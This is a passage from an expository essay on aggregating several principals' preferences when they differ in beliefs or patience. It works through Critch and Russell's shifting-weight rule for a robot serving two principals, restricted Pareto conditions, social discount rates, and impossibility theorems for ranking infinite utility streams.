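The bet does maximise a weighted sum if the robot adds up the values of whole policies *before* it sees the cake, using each person's own probabilities. The rule for what to do afterwards comes from splitting this sum by observation:

1. An efficient policy maximises w_A V_A + w_B V_B for some weights. This follows from the convexity argument in the section on the Pareto frontier, which doesn't require V_A and V_B to use the same beliefs.
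2. Alice's value V_A is an average over everything the robot might observe. The part that follows observation o is P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o], where P_A(o) is the probability she gave to o and the second factor is the utility she would expect after it. Bob's value splits in the same way.
3. What the robot does after o affects only the parts that follow o. So it should choose the action that maximises

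w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[U_B | o]

After each observation, the robot therefore multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to the observation, given the robot's actions and earlier observations. The robot's random choices don't change the weights, because both principals know the policy and give these choices the same probabilities.

With equal starting weights of 1, the scores for the cake are:

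| Robot's choice | Score after red (0.9 for Alice, 0.1 for Bob) | Score after green (0.1 for Alice, 0.9 for Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Share | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 3 | 27 |

After a red cake, Alice has 0.9 of the total weight, above the 2/3 she needs to get the whole cake. The robot would also settle the bet in full from unequal starting weights, as long as Alice's share is between 2/11 and 9/11. But a mild disagreement isn't enough for a bet. If each were only 60 per cent sure, the weights would shift to 0.6 and 0.4 and the robot would share the cake. Both would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

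Critch and Russell prove the rule for any finite number of steps. The robot doesn't have to see the true state, and a principal's utility can depend on the whole history. The principals only have to agree on which actions are available, what the robot might observe and how many steps there are. If they also agree on the probabilities, the factors are equal and the weights keep their original ratio, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If a weight is zero, the rule guarantees only that no other policy is better for everyone. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses this weaker definition of an optimal policy.

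When principals hold different beliefs, their weights change depending on what happens, and not just as time passes, as they do when principals differ in patience. Every load of laundry that doesn't leak multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. After ten dry loads she has 5.6 times his weight. A leak then multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.20, which brings it down to 1.4. If her estimate of one leak in twenty is correct, the ratio typically grows about tenfold every 25 loads. The weights apply to all the robot's decisions, so Bob also gradually loses influence over dinner because he overestimated the chance of a leak.

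A robot can follow the rule with existing planning methods. It plans as if a hidden coin toss had picked Alice or Bob, the world worked as that person believes, and only that person's utilities counted. The starting weights are the odds of the toss. A policy that maximises expected utility in this imaginary problem is efficient in the real one, and the changing weights are the robot's beliefs about how the coin landed.

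Critch warns against taking the coin literally, because it ties facts about the world to facts about whose wishes are correct, which many philosophers would call a confusion. But he suggests that someone who acted this way might feel that evidence about the world was helping them answer a moral question.

### A test on a frozen lake

In the follow-up paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent that follows the rule. They put it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five takes it to an unintended neighbouring square.

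When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned after eight moves and went to goal 1. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8, so the weight had grown about sixfold by the time the agent turned. When moves could slip, the first one did. The first principal had considered a slip impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, so a principal who is completely certain of anything risks losing all influence at once.

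Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point in the plan, since someone who expects little from the rest of it may want to abandon it. Each estimate used 100 simulations based on that principal's beliefs. In the first test, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. This principal gave eight successes in a row a probability of only 0.17, and presumably kept expecting a slip that would decide the test in its favor. In the second test, the first principal lost hope at the first slip.

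The two runs show the agent settling the bet as the theorem requires, but they don't show how real people would react to losing. The contract works only if people accept the result. For example, Bob likes the policy before the robot sees the cake, but he would much rather share once the cake turns out to be red.

### When the robot knows better

Pitis objects that when the robot has better information than its principals, settling their bets leaves them worse off in total. Let q be the probability of a red cake according to the best available evidence. The bet is then worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob, for a total of 30 regardless of q, while sharing gives a total of 40. If q is between 1/3 and 2/3, the bet is worse than sharing for each of them. At q = 0.5, it is worth 15 to each. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 from the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the probability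 of a red cake.

Critch replies that the principals would agree to the shifting weights in advance. When they choose the robot's policy, each expects, by their own beliefs, to get 27 from shifting weights and 20 from sharing. If the designer offers only a robot that shares, neither can choose the policy they prefer. This matters to Critch and Russell because they have in mind parties who can refuse to cooperate, such as two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together or race to build separate ones. A joint system that ignores their different expectations is less attractive to both.

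This reply explains why the principals would sign the contract, but not why the contract would be good for them. That explanation may be enough if the robot can't exist without their consent. It is a weaker defence for a designer who is responsible for how Alice and Bob fare, and whose robot knows that the two colours are equally likely.

The robot could also tell them what it knows. If its evidence convinced them both that red and green were equally likely, each would value the bet at 15 and they would ask it to share instead. Critch and Russell assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further. The objection and the reply therefore conflict only if Alice and Bob don't trust the robot's information, or if it can't give them that information before they decide. Critch considers the assumption unrealistic when one person has seen something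 the other hasn't. He suggests that Alice might trade some of her weight for what Bob knows, but leaves designing such a trade to later work.

Agreement in advance can also fail if one person expects to do worse with the agreement than without it. Suppose Alice is still 90 per cent sure of red, but Bob thinks red is only 40 per cent likely. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Alice expects 27 from this, but Bob expects only 18, less than the 20 he would get from sharing. If they would share without an agreement, Bob won't sign unless he gets a larger starting weight.

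Bob could also lie. If he claims that red has a probability of 0.5, Alice's share of the weight after a red cake drops from 0.69 to 0.64, below 2/3, so the robot shares the cake. Bob still gets all of a green cake. By his true beliefs, this policy is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26 to him, a gain of 8, while Alice's value falls from 27 to 18. Critch lists fallback options and honest reporting among the problems a practical version would have to solve.

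Pitis would rather have designers try to unify people's probabilities. One way is to evaluate everyone's utilities with the robot's probabilities, which makes Harsanyi's theorem apply again. The robot would then share the cake, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. This approach weakens the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also weaken it, as the next section explains.

### Doubt doesn't remove the conflict

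So far, Alice and Bob have each held one exact probability, but people are often less certain than that. Allowing for this doubt does not help the group combine their preferences within a wide class that includes many models of choice under uncertainty. For this class, Zuber (2015) found in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* that consistent aggregation is possible only if everyone, including the decision-maker, maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

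Letting people leave some options unranked helps a little. In Truman Bewley's model, each person has a set of probabilities and finds one option at least as good as another only if every probability in the set supports this. Danan and co-authors showed in 2016 that the group can then respect the preferences everyone shares, as long as the sets overlap. If Alice considers probabilities of red from 0.80 to 0.95 and Bob from 0.70 to 0.85, the group can use any probabilities from 0.80 to 0.85.

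Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows how fragile this solution is. He uses a model that José Heleno Faro proposed in 2015, which generalises Bewley's by letting some probabilities be more plausible than others. A function c gives each probability distribution p a number that is 0 for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. A person finds option f at least as good as option g if, for every p,

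E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)]

An implausible distribution therefore counts against f only if it makes f look much worse than g. Nakamura assumes that for each principal there is some pair of outcomes that only that principal cares about, like the jazz and the dessert, and that if everyone finds f at least as good as g, the group does too. He proves that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with no negative weights, and that any distribution the group finds most plausible must also be among the most plausible for every principal with a positive weight. If no distribution is among the most plausible for every principal, at least one principal must get zero weight.

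To see why, suppose Alice finds a 0.9 probability of red the most plausible, and gives any other probability q a penalty of c(q) = 10(q − 0.9)². Consider a bet that matters only to her, worth 1 to her if the cake is red and 0 otherwise. The minimum of its expected value plus c(q) is 0.875, at q = 0.85, so she finds the bet at least as good as 0.875 for certain. Since nobody else cares about the bet, the group must agree with her. But if the group finds 0.8 the most plausible, the bet's expected value at that probability is 0.8 and the group's own penalty is zero, so the group values the bet at no more than 0.8 and can't agree.

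Smaller differences matter when the stakes are smaller. If the prize is worth 0.1, Alice finds the bet at least as good as 0.08975 for certain. A group whose most plausible probability is 0.89 values it at 0.089, which is too low. So if 0.89 is Bob's only most plausible probability, the group can't give weight to both him and Alice, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as their own. In a group of three, two people who agree on a most plausible distribution could both keep their weight, and only the third would have to lose it.

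The impossibility holds even under weak rationality requirements, since this model lets both the principals and the group leave options unranked and violate transitivity and independence. It also doesn't depend on bets between people, because the same restrictions follow if the group respects unanimity about outcomes that involve no uncertainty and follows each person's preferences on matters that affect only that person. Danan and co-authors found a way to give everyone weight in Bewley's model by applying the Pareto condition only to options on which people's tastes agree. Nakamura explains that their approach doesn't carry over to graded plausibility, and leaves open whether some other reasonable restriction would work.

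## When unanimity should not bind the group

The conflicts over beliefs and over patience both arise because the group must follow every unanimous preference. A designer could have the group follow only some unanimous preferences, but would need to justify treating them differently. One possible justification is that people can agree on a choice for contradictory reasons.

### A duel that both men want

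In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. A man who expects to win with probability p values the duel at p − 5(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 5/6. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both want to fight.

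They can't both be right about who will win. Whatever belief they shared about that, at least one of them would back out. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) used the term *spurious unanimity* for this kind of agreement, in which a disagreement about which outcome is better and a disagreement about facts cancel out. The bet about the cake in the previous section is another case, since Alice wants it only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

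*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone therefore backs a proposal to decide the matter by a two-thirds majority, but at least one side is mistaken.

### Averaging beliefs and tastes separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by limiting the Pareto condition to plans they call *lotteries*, for which everybody agrees on the probability of each outcome. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. They prove that an expected-utility-maximising group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. The weights on the probabilities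 add up to 1, and ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, which only ever concerned lotteries. The part about probabilities is more surprising, since the condition says nothing about events on which people disagree. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. If every principal gives an event a probability of 1/2, the group must too. Otherwise it would care which of two prizes went with the event and which with its opposite, although no principal does.
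2. Take two events, E and F, that are equally likely according to Alice and equally likely according to Bob, though the two people may disagree about how likely that is. Toss a fair coin and consider the event "heads and E, or tails and not F". Both people give it a probability of 1/2, so the group does too. This is possible only if the group finds E and F equally likely.
3. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the principals' probabilities for it. Mixing events with biased coins then shows that the dependence is linear.

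The group can now average Alice's and Bob's probabilities that the washing machine leaks, 0.05 and 0.20, and use 0.125. The earlier argument against this relied on both of them being indifferent between jazz after a leak and jazz after a random draw. Because they disagree about how likely a leak is, jazz after a leak isn't a lottery, so the condition doesn't require the group to share their indifference.

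In the duel, suppose each man is 85 per cent sure that he will win. Averaging their beliefs with equal weights gives each man an even chance of winning. The two men's utilities from a duel add up to −4 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel, even though both men want one.

The restricted condition can still bind a group to a mistake. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*, in which people agree on a probability only because they have different private information. Suppose an alarm sounds if exactly one of two doors is open. Alice has seen only that the front door is open, and Bob has seen only that the back door is open. Each gives the alarm a probability of 1/2, so any plan that depends on the alarm counts as a lottery. Anyone who had talked to both would know that both doors are open and the alarm will stay silent.

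### One belief that would justify the choice for everyone

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep the ordinary Pareto comparison and add a test. Plan f *no-betting-Pareto dominates* plan g if:

- everyone whom the change affects strictly prefers f, according to their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one probability distribution under which all of them would still prefer f if they all believed it.

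The duel fails the second part of the test, because the first man's probability of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6. Failing the test removes one argument for fighting, but it doesn't make "no duel" the group's choice. Averaging beliefs and tastes, by contrast, gives the group a complete ranking.

The test also accepts many agreements between people who disagree about the facts. Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn 10 million dollars if it succeeded and lose the initial 1 million if it failed. She thinks it will succeed with probability 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, offers to put up the million in return for half the profit. He thinks the probability is only 0.3, but the deal is still worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million to him. Any shared probability above 1/6 would justify the deal for both, so their agreement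 doesn't depend on their different beliefs.

Checking the second part doesn't require knowing what people believe. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, f has the higher weighted sum of utilities in some state of the world. With equal weights, the duel scores −4 in both states and not duelling scores 0, so the duel fails. The bet about the cake scores 30 whatever the colour, while sharing scores 40, so the bet fails too.

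The test has a loophole. The duel could have a third possible ending, in which the men throw away their pistols and become friends, worth 1 to each. Even if both men consider this ending impossible, the duel passes the test, because both would want to duel if they were certain of it. Allowing only shared beliefs that are averages of the people's own would close the loophole, as Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong do in a related criterion. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge the loophole but prefer not to restrict beliefs this way, because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and all of them may be.

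### Counting the people who will live with the plan

Discount factors resemble probabilities because both weight rewards, discount factors by date and probabilities by state of the world. Economists have therefore tried similar restrictions on unanimity about time.

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) treats the people alive at each date as a separate generation, which cares about present and future consumption but not past consumption. Under *intergenerational Pareto*, a planner must prefer one plan to another if every person in every generation does, but agreement among only the people alive today does not bind the planner.

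This allows a planner to use one constant discount factor without ignoring anybody. For example, suppose a succession of people all have Alice's tastes and her factor of 0.9, and the planner uses 0.95. Today's Alice, with a weight of 1, contributes 0.9 to the weight on tomorrow's rewards, and tomorrow's Alice can contribute the remaining 0.05 if she gets a weight of 0.05. Together they contribute 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855 to the weight on the following day's rewards. The planner needs 0.9025, so the third Alice gets a weight of 0.0475. Every later weight is positive too. If the planner used 0.8 instead, tomorrow's Alice would need a weight of −0.1, and the planner could act against the preferences of all of them.

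If Bob, whose factor is 0.5, has the same tastes as Alice, the planner's factor only has to exceed 0.5, because the planner can build most of the weights from successive Bobs. But if their tastes differ, successive Bobs can't make up for a shortage in the weights on Alice's rewards, so the planner must be more patient than both. Feng and Ke prove that this is typical when the horizon is long enough, and take it as support for a social discount rate close to zero in matters such as climate policy.

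Such a planner can overrule everyone alive. If Alice and Bob can each have 10 today or 11 tomorrow, Alice values the later payment at 9.9 and Bob values it at 5.5, so both prefer the 10. The planner, with a discount factor of 0.95, values the later payment at 10.45 per person and waits. Intergenerational Pareto permits this because tomorrow's people would rather have the 11. But tomorrow's people will be just as impatient about the day after, so the planner will keep postponing benefits that nobody alive at the time wants to postpone. Feng and Ke name several economists, including Marglin, who thought a government should follow the preferences of people living now.

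### Judging each plan by everyone's patience

Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, weaken unanimity without bringing in future people. Under their *consensus Pareto* condition, the group must prefer plan X only when X gives every person a higher value at every person's discount factor. For example, Alice and Bob must each do better under X at both Alice's discount factor and Bob's.

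In this example, both start with 30 a day for two days. The swap gives Bob more today and Alice more tomorrow, and wastes 1 unit along the way:

| Plan | Alice's rewards | Bob's rewards | Alice at 0.9 | Bob at 0.5 | Alice at 0.5 | Bob at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 57 | 45 | 45 | 57 |
| Swap | 10, 60 | 49, 0 | 64 | 49 | 40 | 49 |

Both people want the swap when each uses their own discount factor. Each would lose from it under the other's factor, so the condition allows the group to refuse. A group that adds up their rewards refuses at any discount factor, because the swap lowers today's total by 1 unit and leaves tomorrow's unchanged.

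If all discount factors differ and nobody's tastes are a combination of other people's, a group with constant discounting meets the condition exactly when it uses one member's discount factor and its reward is a weighted sum of the members' rewards, with no negative weights. The group can therefore take everyone's tastes into account, but only one member's patience.

The group has to pick one of the discount factors rather than average them. If it valued Alice's rewards half at her factor and half at Bob's, its discount factor would rise with delay, as Constantine and Patience's did.

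Hayashi and Lombardi also require the rule to treat people alike and never to jump when preferences change slightly. The group must then weight everyone's tastes equally and always use the discount factor of whoever holds a fixed rank in patience. The conditions don't determine the rank, which could be the median, the highest or the lowest. With three people, the group could always use the second most patient person's discount factor, even if that person is Carla this year and Bob the next.

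### Keeping several discount rates

*On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) starts from a set of discount factors, such as those recommended by a panel of experts who share one measure of how good each moment is. Its first model ranks one stream above another only if the first stream has the higher value at every factor in the set. This condition leaves most disagreements unresolved. For example, it does not rank 10 today against 15 tomorrow for Constantine and Patience, whose factors are 0.5 and 0.8.

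Two further rules settle such cases. The *utilitarian* rule takes a weighted average of the values that the different factors give. With equal weights, this is the couple's original sum, and they take the 10. The *maxmin* rule is the rescaled version of protecting the worst-off, which an earlier section applied to the same couple. It ranks streams by the

lowest value of (1 − δ) × (x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) over the factors δ in the set

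As before, the lowest values are 2 for the 10 and 2.4 for the 15, so the couple wait. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies*, the choice between the rules depends on how much fairness one requires. The utilitarian rule excludes certain comparisons of utility between generations, while the maxmin rule allows them and requires more fairness. A third rule averages in several ways and takes the lowest result.

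When everybody shares the same stream of rewards, these rules follow every unanimous preference but give up stationarity. They can override unanimity only if people have separate rewards, a case Chambers and Echenique don't consider. A designer who first added up Alice's and Bob's rewards for each day would get 60, 60 for equal shares and 59, 60 for the swap. The first stream is better at every discount factor, so all the rules would reject the swap, even though both people want it.

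Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, refine the maxmin rule for a planner who trusts some experts more than others. Before taking the minimum, the planner adds a penalty to the value at each doubtful factor, so that factor is less likely to decide the outcome. A penalty of 2 on Patience's 0.8 raises the lowest value of the 10 to 4. The lowest value of the 15 is now 3.75, at Constantine's 0.5, so the couple take the 10 after all.

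### Paternalism and private trades

Alice and Bob could object that nobody asked the robot to protect them from a choice they both want. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler answer that the men's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, though they don't claim that it should not take place. This is a good answer when the group can stay out of the matter, but it helps less when the robot has to divide the cake one way or the other.

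The objection is harder to answer for patience than for beliefs. Ten loads of laundry without a leak are evidence about Bob's estimate of the chance of leaks, but no observation could show that his discount factor is wrong. Hayashi and Lombardi reply that decision theory derives beliefs from choices too, so on a strict reading beliefs are just as much a matter of taste. They also cite evidence that patience is related to people's upbringing and income, for which individuals aren't fully responsible. They accept that the final judgement is ideological. Their first reply also supports the objection, because if beliefs are only tastes, overriding them needs as much justification as overriding a taste for jazz.

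Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give two examples with identical equations. In one, two people swap an apple for a banana because their tastes differ. In the other, two people bet on the price of oil because one thinks a high price has probability 2/3 and the other thinks 1/3. Approving of the swap but not the bet requires distinguishing beliefs from tastes, which a robot that only observed people's choices might be unable to do.

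Private trades can also undo what the group decides. If the robot always shares the cake, Alice and Bob can agree beforehand that Bob will give Alice his half if the cake is red and Alice will give Bob hers if it is green. This recreates the bet the robot refused. If the robot refuses the swap, Bob can borrow 20 from Alice today and repay 30 tomorrow, which is better for him than the robot's version because nothing is wasted. Hayashi and Lombardi note that over a long future, such trades in competitive markets shrink the wealth of all but the most patient households towards zero.

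The objection is weaker when people can't trade. A country either builds a nuclear power plant or doesn't, and two citizens can't sign a contract that lets one live with the plant and the other without it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider the averages of people's beliefs and tastes a natural basis for such decisions.

A group could also restrict trade where trade is possible. Qu lists several economists who hold that society may be better off if it prevents trades that rest on conflicting beliefs, and Posner and Weyl have proposed an authority that would approve new financial assets much as regulators approve drugs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find the case strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. They suggest, as a first step rather than a policy, that a regulator could assign each fund a standard attitude to risk and ask the parties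 to name one belief under which they all gain. In the case of two adults and a cake, banning the side bet would intrude on them far more than anything the robot did by sharing.

### Agreement among people who are unsure

Recent work finds spurious unanimity even when people have the same beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who, as in Bewley's model, prefer one option to another only when every probability in a range supports that preference. They apply the condition from their work on uncertain tastes, that the group must not find f at least as good as g if nobody does.

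In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state A, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in state B the values are reversed. Both think A has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and at 0.2 it is worth 10 to Bob, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the condition, the group therefore cannot find it at least as good either. But the reform's values add up to −40 in both states, so a group that weights the two equally must prefer the status quo.

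Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if each person cares about something that nobody else does, this condition forces the group to ignore people's tastes. Either everyone with a positive weight holds the same single probability, or only one person has a positive weight. To avoid this, they apply the condition only when people's tastes over the relevant outcomes agree. For every way of picking one plausible belief from each person, the group must then keep some weighted average of those beliefs.

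Suppose that the reform is now worth 30 in state A and −70 in state B to both politicians, so it is worthwhile if the probability of A is at least 0.7. Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither is sure that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An earlier rule, which requires only that the group's beliefs be averages of its members' beliefs, would let the group adopt 0.8 as its only belief and approve the reform. Under the new rule, the group must keep some belief between 0.3 and 0.6, so it can't approve the reform.

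In their 2026 paper on people who are unsure of their tastes, Kurata and Nakamura also examine a much weaker condition: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group must not judge the second at least as good as the first. This guarantees only that at least one of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person, so any others could reflect nobody's tastes.

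Nakamura connects his requirement of a shared most plausible belief to betting among people who find some beliefs more plausible than others. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki found in 2008 that the same condition determines whether such people can reach an efficient allocation without betting against each other. A designer who can't give every principal weight should therefore expect the principals to want to bet against each other too.

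## Treating every period equally over an endless future

Feng and Ke's planner in the previous section counted people who don't exist yet but still discounted their rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away has less than 0.00003 of the weight of the same reward today. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) cites many earlier thinkers who objected to such discounting, including Frank Ramsey, who attributed it to a weak imagination.

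To treat periods equally, we can make each period a principal. A period prefers whichever stream gives it the higher reward, and the conditions on aggregation rules then apply to periods instead of people. Under strong Pareto, raising the reward in one period and lowering none makes a stream better. *Anonymity* requires that a stream stay equally good when its rewards change places. It comes in two main versions:

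- **Finite anonymity** covers reorderings that move the rewards of only finitely many periods.
- **Full anonymity** covers every reordering, including those that move infinitely many.

If time ends after a fixed number of periods, the versions of anonymity coincide, and a plain sum of rewards satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. Over an endless future, full anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto. Take the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and raise its first 0 to 1. The result is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is better by strong Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can move the nth 1 of the old stream to the position of the nth 1 in the new stream, for every n, and do the same with the 0s. The new stream is therefore a reordering of the old one, and under full anonymity the two are equally good.

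The same matching shows that full anonymity can't distinguish a future in which 99 periods in every 100 go well from one in which 1 in 100 does. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives this example, and another in which even weak Pareto fails. Let periods 1, 3, 5, … have rewards 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, and let periods 2, 4, 6, … have rewards 2 − 1/2, 2 − 1/4, 2 − 1/6, … . Now move every reward one place along the chain

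… → 6 → 4 → 2 → 1 → 3 → 5 → …

Period 1 now gets 1.5 instead of 1, period 2 gets 1.75 instead of 1.5, and period 3 gets 1 instead of 1/3. Every period gains, although we have only reordered the rewards.

The conflict with the Pareto condition comes from the endless chain, along which no reward ever returns to its starting place. According to *Ordering infinite utility streams* (Lauwers, 2009), theorists therefore usually restrict anonymity to families of reorderings compatible with that condition. For example, *fixed-step anonymity* divides time into blocks of equal length and allows reordering only within blocks. It implies that 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equally good, which finite anonymity doesn't.

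Fixed-step anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto, but not with strong Pareto and stationarity together. Fixed-step anonymity makes 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … equally good, since both are reorderings of 1, 0, 1, 0, … within blocks of two. Both begin with 0, so by stationarity they remain equally good when that 0 is removed, which leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … . By fixed-step anonymity, the first of these is as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, … . By strong Pareto, the second is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, … because it has a 1 instead of a 0 in the first period and is otherwise the same. The second is therefore better than the first, which contradicts their being equally good.

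### No value function can do it

Finite anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto only when we add further requirements, such as continuity. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking of streams with rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. He credited the result to Menahem Yaari. Continuity requires that if x is better than y, every stream close enough to x is also better than y, and x is better than every stream close enough to y. The distance between two streams is the largest gap between their rewards in any period (strictly, the supremum of the gaps).

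Lauwers points out that the meaning of continuity depends on how one measures distance, and that under one measure every ranking is continuous. Dropping continuity still leaves a conflict, however. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function that gives each stream a real number meets both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if every reward is 0 or 1. To see why, suppose that such a function W exists.

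1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order as q₁, q₂, q₃, … . For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream with a 1 in period n if qₙ is below p, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Let y(p) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(y(p)) is higher than W(x(p)), so there is an interval of numbers between them.
3. Take a larger number p′. The stream x(p′) has all the 1s of x(p) and infinitely many more, whereas y(p) has only one more. If x(p′) has a 0 where y(p) has its extra 1, move that 1 to a period in which x(p′) has a 1 and x(p) doesn't. By finite anonymity, W stays the same. Now x(p′) is nowhere lower than y(p) and somewhere higher, so W(x(p′)) is above W(y(p)). The intervals for p and p′ therefore don't overlap.
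4. Every interval contains a rational number, so each p has a rational number of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational ones.

Diamond's theorem follows from Basu and Mitra's result, because any complete ranking that meets strong Pareto and Diamond's continuity condition can be represented by a function. Basu and Mitra's result is more serious for a designer, because standard planning methods compare policies by their values, and no function that assigns values to all streams can both treat periods equally and rise with every improvement.

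### Rankings that nobody can describe

Streams can be ranked without assigning numbers to them, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete, transitive rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He starts with the comparisons that the two conditions force. Stream x is better than stream y if some finite reordering of x is at least as high as y in every period and higher in at least one. This rule leaves most pairs of streams unranked, so he uses a general lemma to extend the partial ranking to a complete one.

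The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Svensson's proof therefore gives no way to tell which of two streams his ranking places higher.

Zame proved that any complete, transitive ranking that meets finite anonymity and weak Pareto is a *non-measurable* set of pairs of streams, meaning that we can't consistently assign it a probability. We can neither prove nor refute that such rankings exist using the usual axioms of set theory with the weaker form of choice that most of economics and classical analysis needs. Even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly definable ranking can be proved to meet the conditions.

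Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. His version allows only rewards of 0 and 1, and does not require the ranking to favor an improvement unless it affects infinitely many periods. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared proofs of this kind to announcing that a treasure exists without disclosing where it is, and adds that nobody will ever find this one.

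Weakening the Pareto condition doesn't necessarily help. In *On the representation and construction of equitable social welfare orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti require a ranking to count an improvement only if, roughly, the share of periods it reaches doesn't shrink to zero as the horizon lengthens. They still find that no value function represents such a ranking, and that if such a ranking exists, so does the same kind of indescribable set.

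In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen proved that some of these rankings strictly order almost every pair of streams. They also found the faulty step in Zame's argument that the rankings leave almost all pairs tied. Zame's other theorems stand, so a programmer still can't write one of these rankings down.

### The first period as dictator

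These theorems allow a ranking to use the sizes of rewards. Under Arrow's conditions, a ranking of x and y can use only which periods are better under x and which are better under y. The proof of Arrow's theorem shrinks a decisive coalition until one person is left, but with infinitely many principals the shrinking may never end. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are compatible in this infinite case.

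John Ferejohn and Talbot Page proved in 1978 that if stationarity is also required, there is again a dictator, and it is always the first period. The explanation uses one step of the proof of Arrow's theorem, which shows that if a decisive coalition is split in two, one of the parts is decisive.

1. Split all periods into odd and even ones. Suppose the even ones are decisive. Let periods 2, 4, 6, … prefer x, let periods 3, 5, 7, … prefer y, and let both streams give period 1 the same reward. The group prefers x. Now drop period 1, so that every reward comes one period earlier. The odd periods now prefer x and the even ones prefer y, so the group prefers y. This violates stationarity, so the odd periods must be the decisive ones.
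2. Split the odd periods into period 1 alone and periods 3, 5, 7, … . Suppose the latter are decisive. Let them prefer x, let the even periods prefer y, and let period 1 again be indifferent. The group prefers x. Once we drop period 1, the even periods prefer x and the odd ones prefer y, so the group prefers y. This violates stationarity again, so period 1 is decisive by itself.

If two options are equally good in period 1, stationarity lets us drop that period, and period 2 then determines the choice in the same way. The group would therefore accept any loss in all later periods for the smallest gain today.

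Discounting avoids this result because it uses the sizes of rewards, so a large enough gain tomorrow can outweigh a small loss today. But Ferejohn and Page, whom Lauwers quotes, concluded that looking for a fair discount rate is futile. They suggested finding broader principles of fairness between periods, which could rule out the worst outcomes of discounting.

### Neither the present nor the far future

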